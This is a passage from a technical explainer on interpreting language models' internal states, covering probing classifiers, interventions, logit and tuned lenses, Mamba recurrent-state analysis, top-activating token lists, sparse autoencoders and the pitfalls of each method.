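| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, ELMo's first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the classifier raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on random tags. The larger classifier evidently memorises very well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such classifiers, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

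Classifiers are hardly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that a classifier relies on word identity when it reads the untrained network, but has to use information that ELMo learned from context when it reads the second layer. This explanation is plausible, though selectivity is only indirect evidence for it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the classifier. Each tag depends on the word, so a state that makes the word easy to identify also makes its tag easy to learn. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the classifier is powerful or that the state makes words easy to identify.

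Hahn and Baroni test the classifier on words it wasn't trained on, so memorised labels can't help. If the labels were random, it would score about 50 per cent.

The right control depends on which shortcut a classifier could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses classifiers to predict which hidden states from a transformer's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a classifier could do well from a state's position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main classifiers did better than their controls.

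### Whether the network uses the information

Even a selective classifier can find information that the network doesn't use in its predictions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the standard criticisms of the method. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) gives an example from Basque, using a bidirectional LSTM trained to restore missing suffixes. When the network chose the wrong suffix, classifiers could often still recover the information needed for the right one. These classifiers had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves rather than read it from the hidden state.

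A more direct test is to change the information in the state and see whether the predictions change. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues did this in *Under the Hood* (2018), using the 650-unit English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. They first trained classifiers to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural from the hidden state, the cell state and each gate in both layers.

On the upper layer's cell state, the classifiers averaged 91 per cent accuracy for sentences in which the LSTM preferred the right verb form, but only 65 per cent for the others. On the lower layer's, the averages were 76 and 58 per cent. The information the classifiers decode is therefore related to the model's success, although this is only a correlation.

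Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the cell state at each word and tested it at all the other positions. The test sentences each had five words between subject and verb, including an attractor three words after the subject. A classifier trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, but classifiers trained at the words in between worked well at each other's positions. They infer that the LSTM uses one code for number at the subject, then a more stable one until the verb. An analyst who trained a classifier only at the subject could wrongly conclude that the network soon forgets the number.

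In the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, decoding was already less accurate at the subject, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, accuracy fell below chance. A classifier that is wrong more often than chance is picking up something systematic, most likely the number of the attractor, though Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the state no longer contains any information about number.

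For the intervention, they stopped the LSTM just after the subject and used the classifiers to nudge its hidden and cell states in both layers towards the correct number. With logistic regression, the change is

h′ = h + 0.5 (y − p) w

where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and p is the classifier's probability of "plural". If the subject is plural and p is 0.3, this adds 0.35 w to the state. If p is already 0.98, it adds only 0.01 w, so the method mainly changes states that the classifier misreads. The LSTM then processes the rest of the sentence as usual.

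Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonce sentences. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the change, "suggests" was about twice as probable, if the published scores are natural logarithms. The probabilities of the words before the verb barely changed.

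The gain on original sentences is less impressive than it looks because it is a net improvement of only three sentences out of 41. On the nonce sentences, the net improvement is 18 out of 369. The correction also requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to improve the model in practice. It does show that changing the state along the direction found by the classifier can affect the model's prediction of a verb several words later. Two further controls would strengthen the evidence. Pushing the state towards the wrong number should reduce accuracy, and adding a random change of the same size should have little effect.

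More recent work on Mamba also combines classifiers with interventions. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) gave Mamba-2 models a name to look up, then a long phone book. Accuracy fell as the phone book grew, but improved greatly when a marker was placed next to the right entry. Classifiers could tell the right entry from the others within one or two layers with the marker, but needed almost ten without it.

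Each Mamba layer has a gate that sets how strongly it writes the current token into its recurrent state and how much of the old content it keeps. In unmarked phone books, the gates began to distinguish the right entry several layers later than the token representations did. Yarden and colleagues then copied the gate values for the ten digits of the phone number from a marked run into an unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked phone books, and copying in the other direction removed the marker's benefit. The gates therefore have a strong causal effect on retrieval.

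### Reading the state through the output layer

Instead of training a classifier for each property, an analyst can apply the model's output layer to an intermediate vector and look at the resulting word probabilities. This is easiest in models with a residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its result before the output layer reads the final version. Many modern recurrent models have one. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, describe two versions of the method. If hₗ is the residual stream at layer l, they are

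logit lens = output layer(hₗ)

tuned lens = output layer(Aₗ hₗ + bₗ)

The logit lens leaves out everything the remaining layers would add. The tuned lens includes a map for each layer, with matrix Aₗ and constant vector bₗ. An analyst trains each map to match the model's final predicted probabilities, so the training needs no labels for grammar or meaning.

In a standard LSTM, each layer passes on a new vector instead of adding to a shared one. The output layer therefore works only on the top layer's hidden state, where it gives the model's ordinary prediction. Getting predictions from a lower layer or the cell state would require training a map.

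A lens detects only information in a form that can influence the next-word prediction, whereas a classifier can detect it in any form. After "The keys to the", a classifier might decode "plural" from the state perfectly while the lens shows only a list of likely nouns, such as "cabinet". A lens can miss information that the network stores for later predictions, so a property may be present even if the lens doesn't show it.

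The two methods can also disagree about a model's answer. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". Classifiers trained only on the Alice prompts could often recover the correct answer from the residual stream on the Bob prompts. A lens applied to the last layer would reproduce the wrong answer, because its output there is the model's normal output.

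Paulo and colleagues also trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models and one RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. In Mamba, decoding the early layers mostly gave the word the model had just read. Mamba uses the same matrix to represent input words and to score output words, so an analyst could mistake a leftover input word for a prediction.

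The trained map raises the same problem as a trained classifier, because it can perform some of the computation of the layers it bypasses. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) cites an observation that tuned lenses can therefore skip past intermediate representations. In the paper's own experiments on transformers, changing the model did not always have the most effect where a behaviour was most visible.

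### Concepts in Mamba's recurrent state

In Mamba, the residual stream carries information up through the layers at one position, while the recurrent state carries it from one token to the next within a layer. Wang and Reid compared these vectors using the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require a trained map. It measures how a small change in each coordinate of a vector would alter the final residual stream at the current and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. These averages form a matrix that translates either kind of vector into a form the output layer can decode. Because the averages include later positions, the lens can reveal a concept well before the model is about to output the word for it.

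One of Wang and Reid's prompts is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". They treat "Seattle" as an intermediate concept that the model uses to reach "Canada". For each prompt, they found the intermediate concept's highest rank in the vocabulary across 63 layers. The scores below are for Mamba-2 and run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for concepts that ranked nearer the top. "Both" combines the two readings, and the last column repeats this with the coordinates of the recurrent state shuffled.

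| Task | Recurrent state | Residual stream | Both | Both, state shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an intermediate step | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The recurrent state did better than the residual stream on all of these tasks and on a sixth, which involved several languages. Shuffling keeps the number of coordinates the same, so the large gains can't come merely from having more coordinates. But for poetry, the combined score was only slightly above the shuffled control.

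In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state at layer 28 from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned at the last word. In a question about the birthstone emerald, however, "May" became readable in the residual stream but never reached the top 100 in the recurrent state.

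Such results depend heavily on how many layers the analyst examines. After giving Mamba-1 a list of 80 words, Wang and Reid found an average of 0.3 earlier words among the lens's top five when they examined a small selection of layers, and 7.5 when they examined all 63. Another way of counting gave 18.7, so none of these numbers measures how many words the model remembers.

To find out whether the decoded concepts affect the output, Wang and Reid edited the vectors. If a and b are the lens directions for the old and new concepts, scaled to length 1, their new steering method replaces a vector x with

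x′ = x + |x · a| (b − a)

This moves x away from the old concept and towards the new one, by an amount that depends on how strongly x lies along a. They compared it with an existing method that swaps the vector's coordinates along the two directions. In the table, both methods change the residual stream and the recurrent state together. A naming trial succeeds if the new concept is among the model's five most probable next tokens.

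| Test | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the new concept, exchange | 85 of 446 | 114 of 335 | 207 of 728 |
| Naming the new concept, steering | 426 of 446 | 333 of 335 | 677 of 728 |
| Answering a question that depends on it, exchange | 6 of 90 | 7 of 90 | 6 of 90 |

The naming results are weaker evidence than they appear. The lens finds a direction by measuring its effect on the output, so pushing the state towards "Brazil" should make the word "Brazil" more probable. The steering and exchange methods also make changes of different sizes, so comparing them doesn't show which is more efficient.

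Questions that depend on the new concept are a better test of whether the model uses it. After an edit from "Brazil" to "Mexico", for example, the right answer to a question about language would be "Spanish". The steered models often gave the new concept itself instead. Steering only the recurrent state of Mamba-3 produced the right answer in 16 of 90 trials, but steering the residual stream as well produced none. Mamba-3 had answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, so 16 is substantial for this model. Wang and Reid's results don't explain why the additional edit removed the effect.

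## Describing a unit by the tokens that activate it most

A diagnostic classifier can detect only properties that an analyst has thought to label. To look for others, the analyst can take a single unit, collect the places in a text where its activation is highest, and try to work out what those places have in common.

### Making the list

The analyst runs a trained model over a corpus and records every unit's activation after every token. For each unit, a program lists the few tokens with the highest activations, each with the text just before it. The analyst reads these maximally activating tokens and writes a short description of the unit, such as "ends of words". The method needs no labels or further training, and a single pass over the corpus covers every unit.

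The list depends on what the analyst records and how the program sorts it. These values for one LSTM unit are invented:

| Text so far | Cell state, tanh(C) | Output gate | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| she said | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| in 1998 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.72 |

Sorting by the cell state puts "boys" first. Sorting by the hidden state puts "said" first instead, because the output gate was nearly closed at "boys". Sorting by the absolute value of the hidden state puts "1998" first.

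The choice of vector matters in real networks too. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, trained word-level LSTMs with 64 units on more than a dozen languages and recorded the hidden state, the cell state and all three gates. Some cells tracked how many words the model had read, but no unit in the hidden state or gates correlated strongly with this number. When they trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties of the current word, the cell state generally gave the worst results and the input and forget gates the best. Someone who recorded only the cell state would have underestimated how much grammatical information the network had.

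Ranking tokens by a unit's absolute value makes sense for an LSTM's hidden state because the unit's sign is arbitrary. Reversing it doesn't change the network's predictions if the weights that produce and use the unit's value are adjusted to match. But if a unit is strongly positive after plural subjects and strongly negative after singular ones, this ranking mixes the two, and the list may look meaningless. Listing the tokens with the highest and lowest values separately avoids this.

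The printed context has to be long enough to contain whatever the unit responds to. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez printed up to 13 preceding characters, enough to recognise the end of a word but not to show where a long quotation began. They looked at five contexts per unit, out of roughly 6.3 million characters of training text. A longer list would show more of a unit's range but take longer to read. For some of their plots, Qian and colleagues instead averaged a unit's activation over all occurrences of each word. Averages are more stable than five single cases, but they hide any effect of the surrounding text.

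The corpus limits what can appear in the list. If a unit tracks indentation in computer code, a list drawn from a novel won't show it. If the analyst uses the training text, some of the contexts that activate the unit most may be passages the model has memorised, so held-out text is safer.

### From coloured text to ranked lists

Karpathy and colleagues printed passages from *War and Peace* and the Linux source code with each character coloured by the value of tanh(C) in one cell, instead of ranking tokens. Some cells were active inside quotations or comments, and others became more active as the code was indented further. Another cell had a high value at the start of each line, which decayed slowly until the next line break. The colouring shows this decay, but a list of the cell's highest activations would contain only the beginnings of lines, so an analyst might take it for a detector of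 line breaks.

The quotation cell stayed active through a passage of about 230 characters. Training carried error signals back over only 100 characters, so the cell couldn't have learned to do this directly. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

In a 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated that only about 5 per cent of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable. He called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state spreads much of its information over many units. For example, one unit became active inside Wikipedia links, but only after the second of the two opening square brackets. He supposed that a different unit counted the brackets, but did not identify it.

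An analyst can also search in the opposite direction by selecting a stretch of text and looking for the states that are active over it. *LSTMVis* (2016) presents a visualisation tool for this. Its developers tried it on an LSTM trained on strings of nested brackets and digits, where each digit gave the current nesting depth, up to four. The states changed mostly at brackets. To test whether the states reflected depth, the developers selected the string "(4", which reaches the deepest level.

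Qian and colleagues found a hidden unit that was strongly active at function words, especially determiners such as "a". It was still active at these words when the researchers shuffled the sentence, so it was responding to the words themselves and not to their place in the sentence's structure.

Another of their units seemed more abstract. It was active when a preposition introduced a noun phrase, as in "worked in tandem", but not when it belonged to the verb, as in "ratchet up tensions". But in the sentence they show, only "up" and "over" belong to verbs, and neither also introduces a noun phrase. So the unit might just distinguish these two words from others such as "in" and "with". A better test would use the same preposition in both roles, as in "check it in" and "lives in the central area".

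Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, chose units by a formula before reading their lists. They trained GRU networks on image captions and measured how much a unit's activation depends on the context. The measure, called mutual information, is

I(A; C) = sum over a and c of p(a, c) log( p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c)) )

The variable a is one of 20 ranges of activation, each containing 5 per cent of the unit's values, and c is a context, such as the last two words. If a unit is in its top range half the time after "man preparing", compared with 5 per cent of the time overall, the ratio inside the logarithm is 10. If the context makes no difference to the activation, every ratio is 1, so the sum is zero. The measure uses the unit's whole range of values, but the lists that Kádár and colleagues then printed show only the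 top of that range.

One unit in a language model had high values for "people preparing", "teenager preparing" and "gets ready". The last phrase shares no words with the others, so the unit doesn't depend on a particular string. It may respond to the idea of preparation, or to phrases that "to" often follows.

The five strongest contexts for another unit were "cookie attached to", "people sitting in", "purses sitting on", "and talks on" and "desserts sitting next". Kádár and colleagues describe this unit, and units from two other networks, as capturing part of a construction with an animate subject or main word. That description fits one of the other networks, whose list includes "man carrying a" and "person on a". But cookies, purses and desserts aren't animate, so "a noun, a participle and a preposition" would describe this unit's list better.

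### The word unit

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez adopted the top-five method from Kádár and colleagues. They recognised a pattern in about 40 of their model's 256 lists, or 16 per cent, and published three of them. In each context below, the unit's activation peaked at the last character. Some of the contexts are shortened here.

| Name of the unit | Five strongest contexts |
|---|---|
| Punctuation unit | "(1936-1939)", "in 1921.", "13, 1813.", "in 1901.", "(1993-1998)" |
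| Latinate suffix unit | "in inform", "the concentra", "recrea", "was accommoda", "Reyes introdu" |
| Word unit | "predictions", "relativism", "contributions", "were contract", "connections" |

The names are only one way to read these lists. In all five contexts for the punctuation unit, the mark comes right after a year, so "closing punctuation after a date" fits just as well. The Latinate suffix unit may respond to stems that can take "-ion" or one of its variants, whether or not the suffix is likely to come next. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez say that the unit appears to recognise contexts that are likely to precede the suffix, but the most natural continuations of "was accommoda" and "Reyes introdu" are "accommodated" and "introduced".

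They also plotted the word unit's activation over the phrase "its daily paper) grew accordingly". The activation often peaked at the ends of words, but it also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly".

Such a unit might signal the end of a familiar string of letters, or it might predict a space. To tell these apart, they looked at a closing bracket, which is normally followed by a space but doesn't end a familiar word. If the unit predicted spaces, it should have peaked after the bracket in "paper)", but it didn't. Over the whole training set, the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability that the model gave to a space was only 0.08, so a straight-line fit would explain about 0.6 per cent of the variation. They concluded that the unit more plausibly signals the end of a familiar pattern.

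These checks show that the unit doesn't simply track the probability of a space. They are weaker evidence against the unit helping to predict a space, because it could raise the score for a space after finished words while other units raise it after brackets.

The low correlation also raises doubts about the name "word unit". A good character model gives a space a high probability after most finished words, so a unit that reliably peaked at word ends should correlate much more strongly with that probability. The unit must either miss many word ends or be active in many other places. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez favour the second possibility, noting that a suffix often follows the strings at which the unit peaks.

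The description still led to a useful experiment. If the model finds boundaries inside words by recognising strings that could be whole words, it should do better on "drink+ing" than on "dis+like", because "drink" is a word and "dis" isn't. The researchers trained a second LSTM to mark these boundaries from the frozen model's states, using a set of 2,275 segmented word forms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked boundaries that were correct with the share of true boundaries it found, was 68.9 for boundaries where a word could end and 27.6 for the others.

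Some of its errors fit the same explanation. For example, it split "antenna" after "ant". It also split "included" after "in", but not "intensely" when it followed "the Himalayan regions of", where the preposition "in" would be ungrammatical. The model's state therefore seems to contain information about where a word could end in its context. But the second LSTM used all the units, so the experiment doesn't show that this information comes from the word unit.

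### The same search without spaces

Hahn and Baroni looked for similar units in their character models, which were trained on text without spaces. They started with the hypothesis that some unit marks word ends, rather than with lists of the tokens that activate each unit most. They took 10,000 positions from the training text, half of them at the last character of a word, and correlated each unit's activation with whether the position was a word end.

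The highest correlations in the LSTMs were 0.58 for English, 0.69 for German and 0.57 for Italian. Only a few units in each network had a high correlation. Picking the best of many units inflates the result slightly, but chance can't explain correlations this large, because with 10,000 positions even the best of several thousand unrelated units would rarely have a correlation above 0.05. The researchers missed these units in an early version of the analysis because they considered only correlations of at least 0.70.

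They then trained a classifier with a single parameter, a threshold on the unit's activation that separates word ends from other positions. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the full hidden layer.

| Test of the LSTMs | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text, one unit, F1 | 87.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| Running text, full layer, F1 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| New words, one unit, accuracy in per cent | 77.5 | 80.8 | 75.5 |
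| New words, full layer, accuracy in per cent | 90.0 | 79.7 | 82.9 |

On running text, marking every character as a word end would give an F1 of only about 33 if one character in five ended a word. The second test is stricter because no word in the test data appeared in the classifier's training data, and guessing would give 50 per cent. One unit therefore contains much of the information about word ends, including for words that weren't used to set the threshold. In German, the single unit did slightly better than the full layer. The full-layer classifier fitted about a thousand weights to 1,000 examples, so it may have overfitted.

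The simple recurrent networks had no comparable unit. Their full layers scored between 85.0 and 91.5 on running text, close to the LSTMs, but their best single units scored only 65.6 to 71.3. Information about word ends was present in these networks but spread over more units, so an analyst reading lists of top tokens could easily have missed it.

The errors help show what the LSTM units respond to. Some are unavoidable for a model that reads from left to right. For example, the English unit peaked after "but" in the surname "Buttrich", before the model had read the rest of the word. Others follow the structure of words, as when the German unit divided "Hauptaufgabe" (main task) into "haupt", "auf" and "gabe".

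Hahn and Baroni examined the most common German errors in the test with new words. The strings of at least three letters that the classifier wrongly split off included seven words that form many compounds, such as "haupt", and seven endings, such as "-lich". The classifier also missed boundaries within common combinations, such as "bis zu" (up to) and "Los Angeles". They concluded that the unit tracks salient linguistic boundaries at several levels, from parts of words to fixed phrases.

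Other errors suggest a simpler description, "the end of a common string". The classifier split off "chaft", although the suffix is "-schaft", and it separated "sie" (she) from the rest of "sieben" (seven). These strings are common but aren't meaningful parts of the words. The simpler description would also cover "haupt" and "bis zu", and it is close to what Kementchedjhieva and Lopez had proposed.

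These units can't be predicting spaces, because the text has none, but they could still help predict the next character. Some letters are much more common at the start of a word than inside one, so a unit that is active at word ends could help the model adjust its probabilities. The description helped researchers decide where to look and make sense of the errors, but it didn't establish whether the model's predictions depend on the unit.

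### Describing sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers kept using this method after moving from LSTMs to transformers. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of single neurons in GPT-2. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that many researchers then moved away from single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron, for example, was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

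A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to divide such mixtures into simpler parts. It converts one of the model's internal vectors, z, into a much longer vector h, most of whose coordinates are zero, and then reconstructs z from it:

h = ReLU(z W + b)

z′ = h V + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W and V are weight matrices, and b and d are constant vectors. Training minimises the squared difference between z and z′ plus a penalty on the size of h. Each coordinate of h is called a feature, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. Because features are never negative, there is no longer any need to choose between signed and absolute values.

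Researchers still usually describe a feature from its strongest examples. According to *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026), a prominent approach is to run the model over a large corpus, collect the text that activates each feature most, and ask a language model to summarise the shared pattern. The paper objects that such a summary describes what the examples have in common, not what the feature represents. It also found that the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a collection produced this way, vary substantially in reliability.

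Their alternative describes a new feature without using examples. It adds the feature's direction, which is its row of V, to the internal vectors of a language model they trained to output a description. But they trained that model on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia descriptions, which another language model had filtered for coherence, specificity and consistency with the examples. The researchers also evaluated the results against Neuronpedia descriptions, and the best version agreed with them 56.1 per cent of the time on strictly filtered features sampled from across the autoencoder. As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, agreement doesn't establish that a description is correct, because the Neuronpedia descriptions were inferred from top examples.

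## Where maximally activating tokens mislead

A list of top tokens can have an obvious pattern and still mislead an analyst about what a unit does. The pattern may come from the corpus, or it may hold only for the few examples that made the list. In a recurrent network, the cause of a high activation can also be many words earlier in the text. An analyst can check for all of these problems, but most of the checks take longer than making the list.

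### Patterns that come from the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a transformer. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text and a sample of novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT computes at a marker before the first word. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences in a corpus that gave it the highest values.

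The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets, and any one dataset's list would have supported a confident description of the neuron. On Quora, they were questions about what certain songs mean. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, they were about a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

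Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random selection. For comparison, some of the top examples were for random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in random proportions.

| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 2 | 3 |
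| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 6 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 11 | 14 |

The second row is the most damaging, because nobody would expect a random mixture of 768 numbers to stand for a concept. If random directions produce patterns as often as neurons do, a pattern is no evidence that the neuron is special. In the last row, a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets on average, so one annotator isn't enough.

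Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. That average probably comes from few neurons, since the published counts add up to only 25 sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentence vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each corpus occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction resemble one another but differ between corpora. Some directions have a more stable meaning. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency from the lowest fifth of the neuron's activations to the highest. Only 1.9 per cent of the pairs had such a trend in all four corpora, but that is far more than chance would produce.

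BERT is neither recurrent nor trained on next-token prediction. It learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. There is some evidence for recurrent models from Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019), in *TX-Ray*. They trained an LSTM language model with 1,500 units on Wikipedia articles, then ran it on film reviews without further training. For each token, they recorded only the most active unit. They then compared each unit's tokens in the two corpora using the Hellinger distance:

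H = (1/√2) × √( sum over tokens of (√p − √q)² )

p and q are a token's shares of the unit's recorded activation in the two corpora. H is 0 if the shares are identical for every token and 1 if no token has a share in both corpora.

Unit 1360 changed little. It was active for "no" in both corpora, although in the reviews it was also active for "but" and for film words such as "shots". Unit 637 changed a lot, but it had only two tokens to begin with, so the change may reflect how rarely it was the most active unit. Most units stayed in use, since 1,323 were the most active one for at least one token in both corpora, but this count doesn't show whether their tokens stayed the same. A closer counterpart to the BERT experiment would compare an LSTM's units with random directions in its state, using several corpora.

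A unit's description is suspect when it could also describe the corpus, such as "dates" for a unit studied on Wikipedia. The obvious remedy is to test the unit on a second corpus of a different kind, and using a mixed corpus also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) used the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. Every set of top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

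### The rest of the range

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez read five contexts for each unit, less than a millionth of the positions in their training text. A unit's other activations also affect the network's output, and they may have different causes.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its top examples in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The table shows the share of the total change that came from the images that activated the neuron most.

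| Images included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 100 images had, on average, more than seven times the effect of an average image, but the remaining images together accounted for 98.5 per cent of the total effect. The measure may exaggerate how widely the effect is spread, because it adds up thousands of tiny changes regardless of sign. The result also comes from a vision network, and the proportions could be quite different in an LSTM.

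A neuron's lower activations can have a different meaning from its highest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports a similar case in the transformer language model Pythia-12B. When one neuron's activation was above 5, it responded almost exclusively to phrases such as "for example". Many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5, so "the example neuron" is an accurate name only for the top of its range.

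Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to fit the description to every activation level. They describe a neuron as a weighted sum:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. One description begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each concept's name stands for the probability that the concept is present in the image. A program chooses up to ten concepts, adding another only if it improves the predictions of the neuron's activations enough. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neurons' real activations with predicted ones, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

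For a language model, the analyst would need a list of candidate concepts and a way to detect each one in text. An easier check is to divide a unit's activations into bands and read a few contexts from each. A description of the unit that fits only the highest band is incomplete.

### When the cause lies earlier in the text

Top-token lists are a particular problem in recurrent networks because a unit can hold a value long after the word that caused it. The table shows an invented LSTM unit that follows the storage scheme Lakretz and colleagues describe. It stores 0.9 in its cell at a plural subject, keeps that value until the verb and clears it there. In the table, f is the forget gate and i is the input gate.

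The last two columns give the hidden state for two output gates. One opens only at the last word before the verb, and the other opens at every noun. An open gate makes the hidden state tanh(0.9), or about 0.72.

| Word | f | i | Cell state | Hidden state, gate opens before the verb | Hidden state, gate opens at nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| keys | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
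| near | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| old | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| door | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five words tie for the highest cell state, and four of them are unrelated to the stored value. Over a whole corpus, the cell-state list would fill with words that stand between plural subjects and their verbs. Many would be "the", so an analyst might call this a determiner unit. The hidden-state list depends on the output gate, even though the unit stores the same information in each case. The list contains the last words before verbs with the first gate, and nouns, including singular ones such as "door", with the second.

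In a real network, exact ties are unlikely, so tiny differences decide the order. If each intervening word added 0.01 to the cell, "door" would reach 0.94 and rank above "keys", and the list would favour words at the end of long interruptions. If the forget gate were 0.98 instead of 1, "door" would fall to 0.83 and "keys" would rank first, so the list would show the subjects themselves.

Trained networks contain units that hold values in this way. Lakretz and colleagues found some that store grammatical number. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports units in translation models that distinguish words inside brackets or quotation marks from words outside them. Often a single unit did this much better than any other in its model. The top tokens for such a unit could be any words that occur inside brackets. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation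 of Deep NLP Models* (2021) reports that units that track a word's position in the sentence were among the most important in the 2018 study. If a unit's value rises with each word, its top tokens would come from the ends of long sentences and have little else in common.

One sign of a misleading list is that it contains unrelated words, many of them function words, with nearly equal activations. Sorting tokens by the change in the cell state, Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁, often fixes this. For the invented unit, the change is 0.9 at "keys", zero at the next four words and −0.9 at the verb, so the new list would contain plural subjects. This won't work as well for a unit that builds up its value gradually.

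An analyst can also change the earlier text and check whether the activation persists. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) erases one word at a time from the input to sentiment classifiers, including a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, and measures the effect on the output. The same procedure works for a unit's activation. In the example, deleting "old" would leave the cell at 0.9, while replacing "keys" with "key" would remove the stored value. Replacing a word is usually better than deleting it because the sentence stays grammatical.

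Neo and colleagues shorten the text automatically by cutting words from the beginning for as long as the neuron keeps at least 80 per cent of its original activation. They reduced a whole news article to "while baseball stadiums can come and" for a neuron that helps predict "go". For the invented unit, the method would stop at "keys near the old door", leaving the cause as the first word. But the cuts can also create patterns. When GPT-4 wrote descriptions from the shortened texts, it sometimes mentioned their length, which was often a result of the cutting.

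### Negative values and closed gates

Suppose the invented unit also stores −0.9 for singular subjects. It then distinguishes three situations: a plural subject awaiting its verb, a singular one, and neither. An analyst who sorted by the signed value and read only the top of the ranking would see only the plural cases and call it a plural unit. The singular cases would be at the bottom, below all the positions where the unit is at zero.

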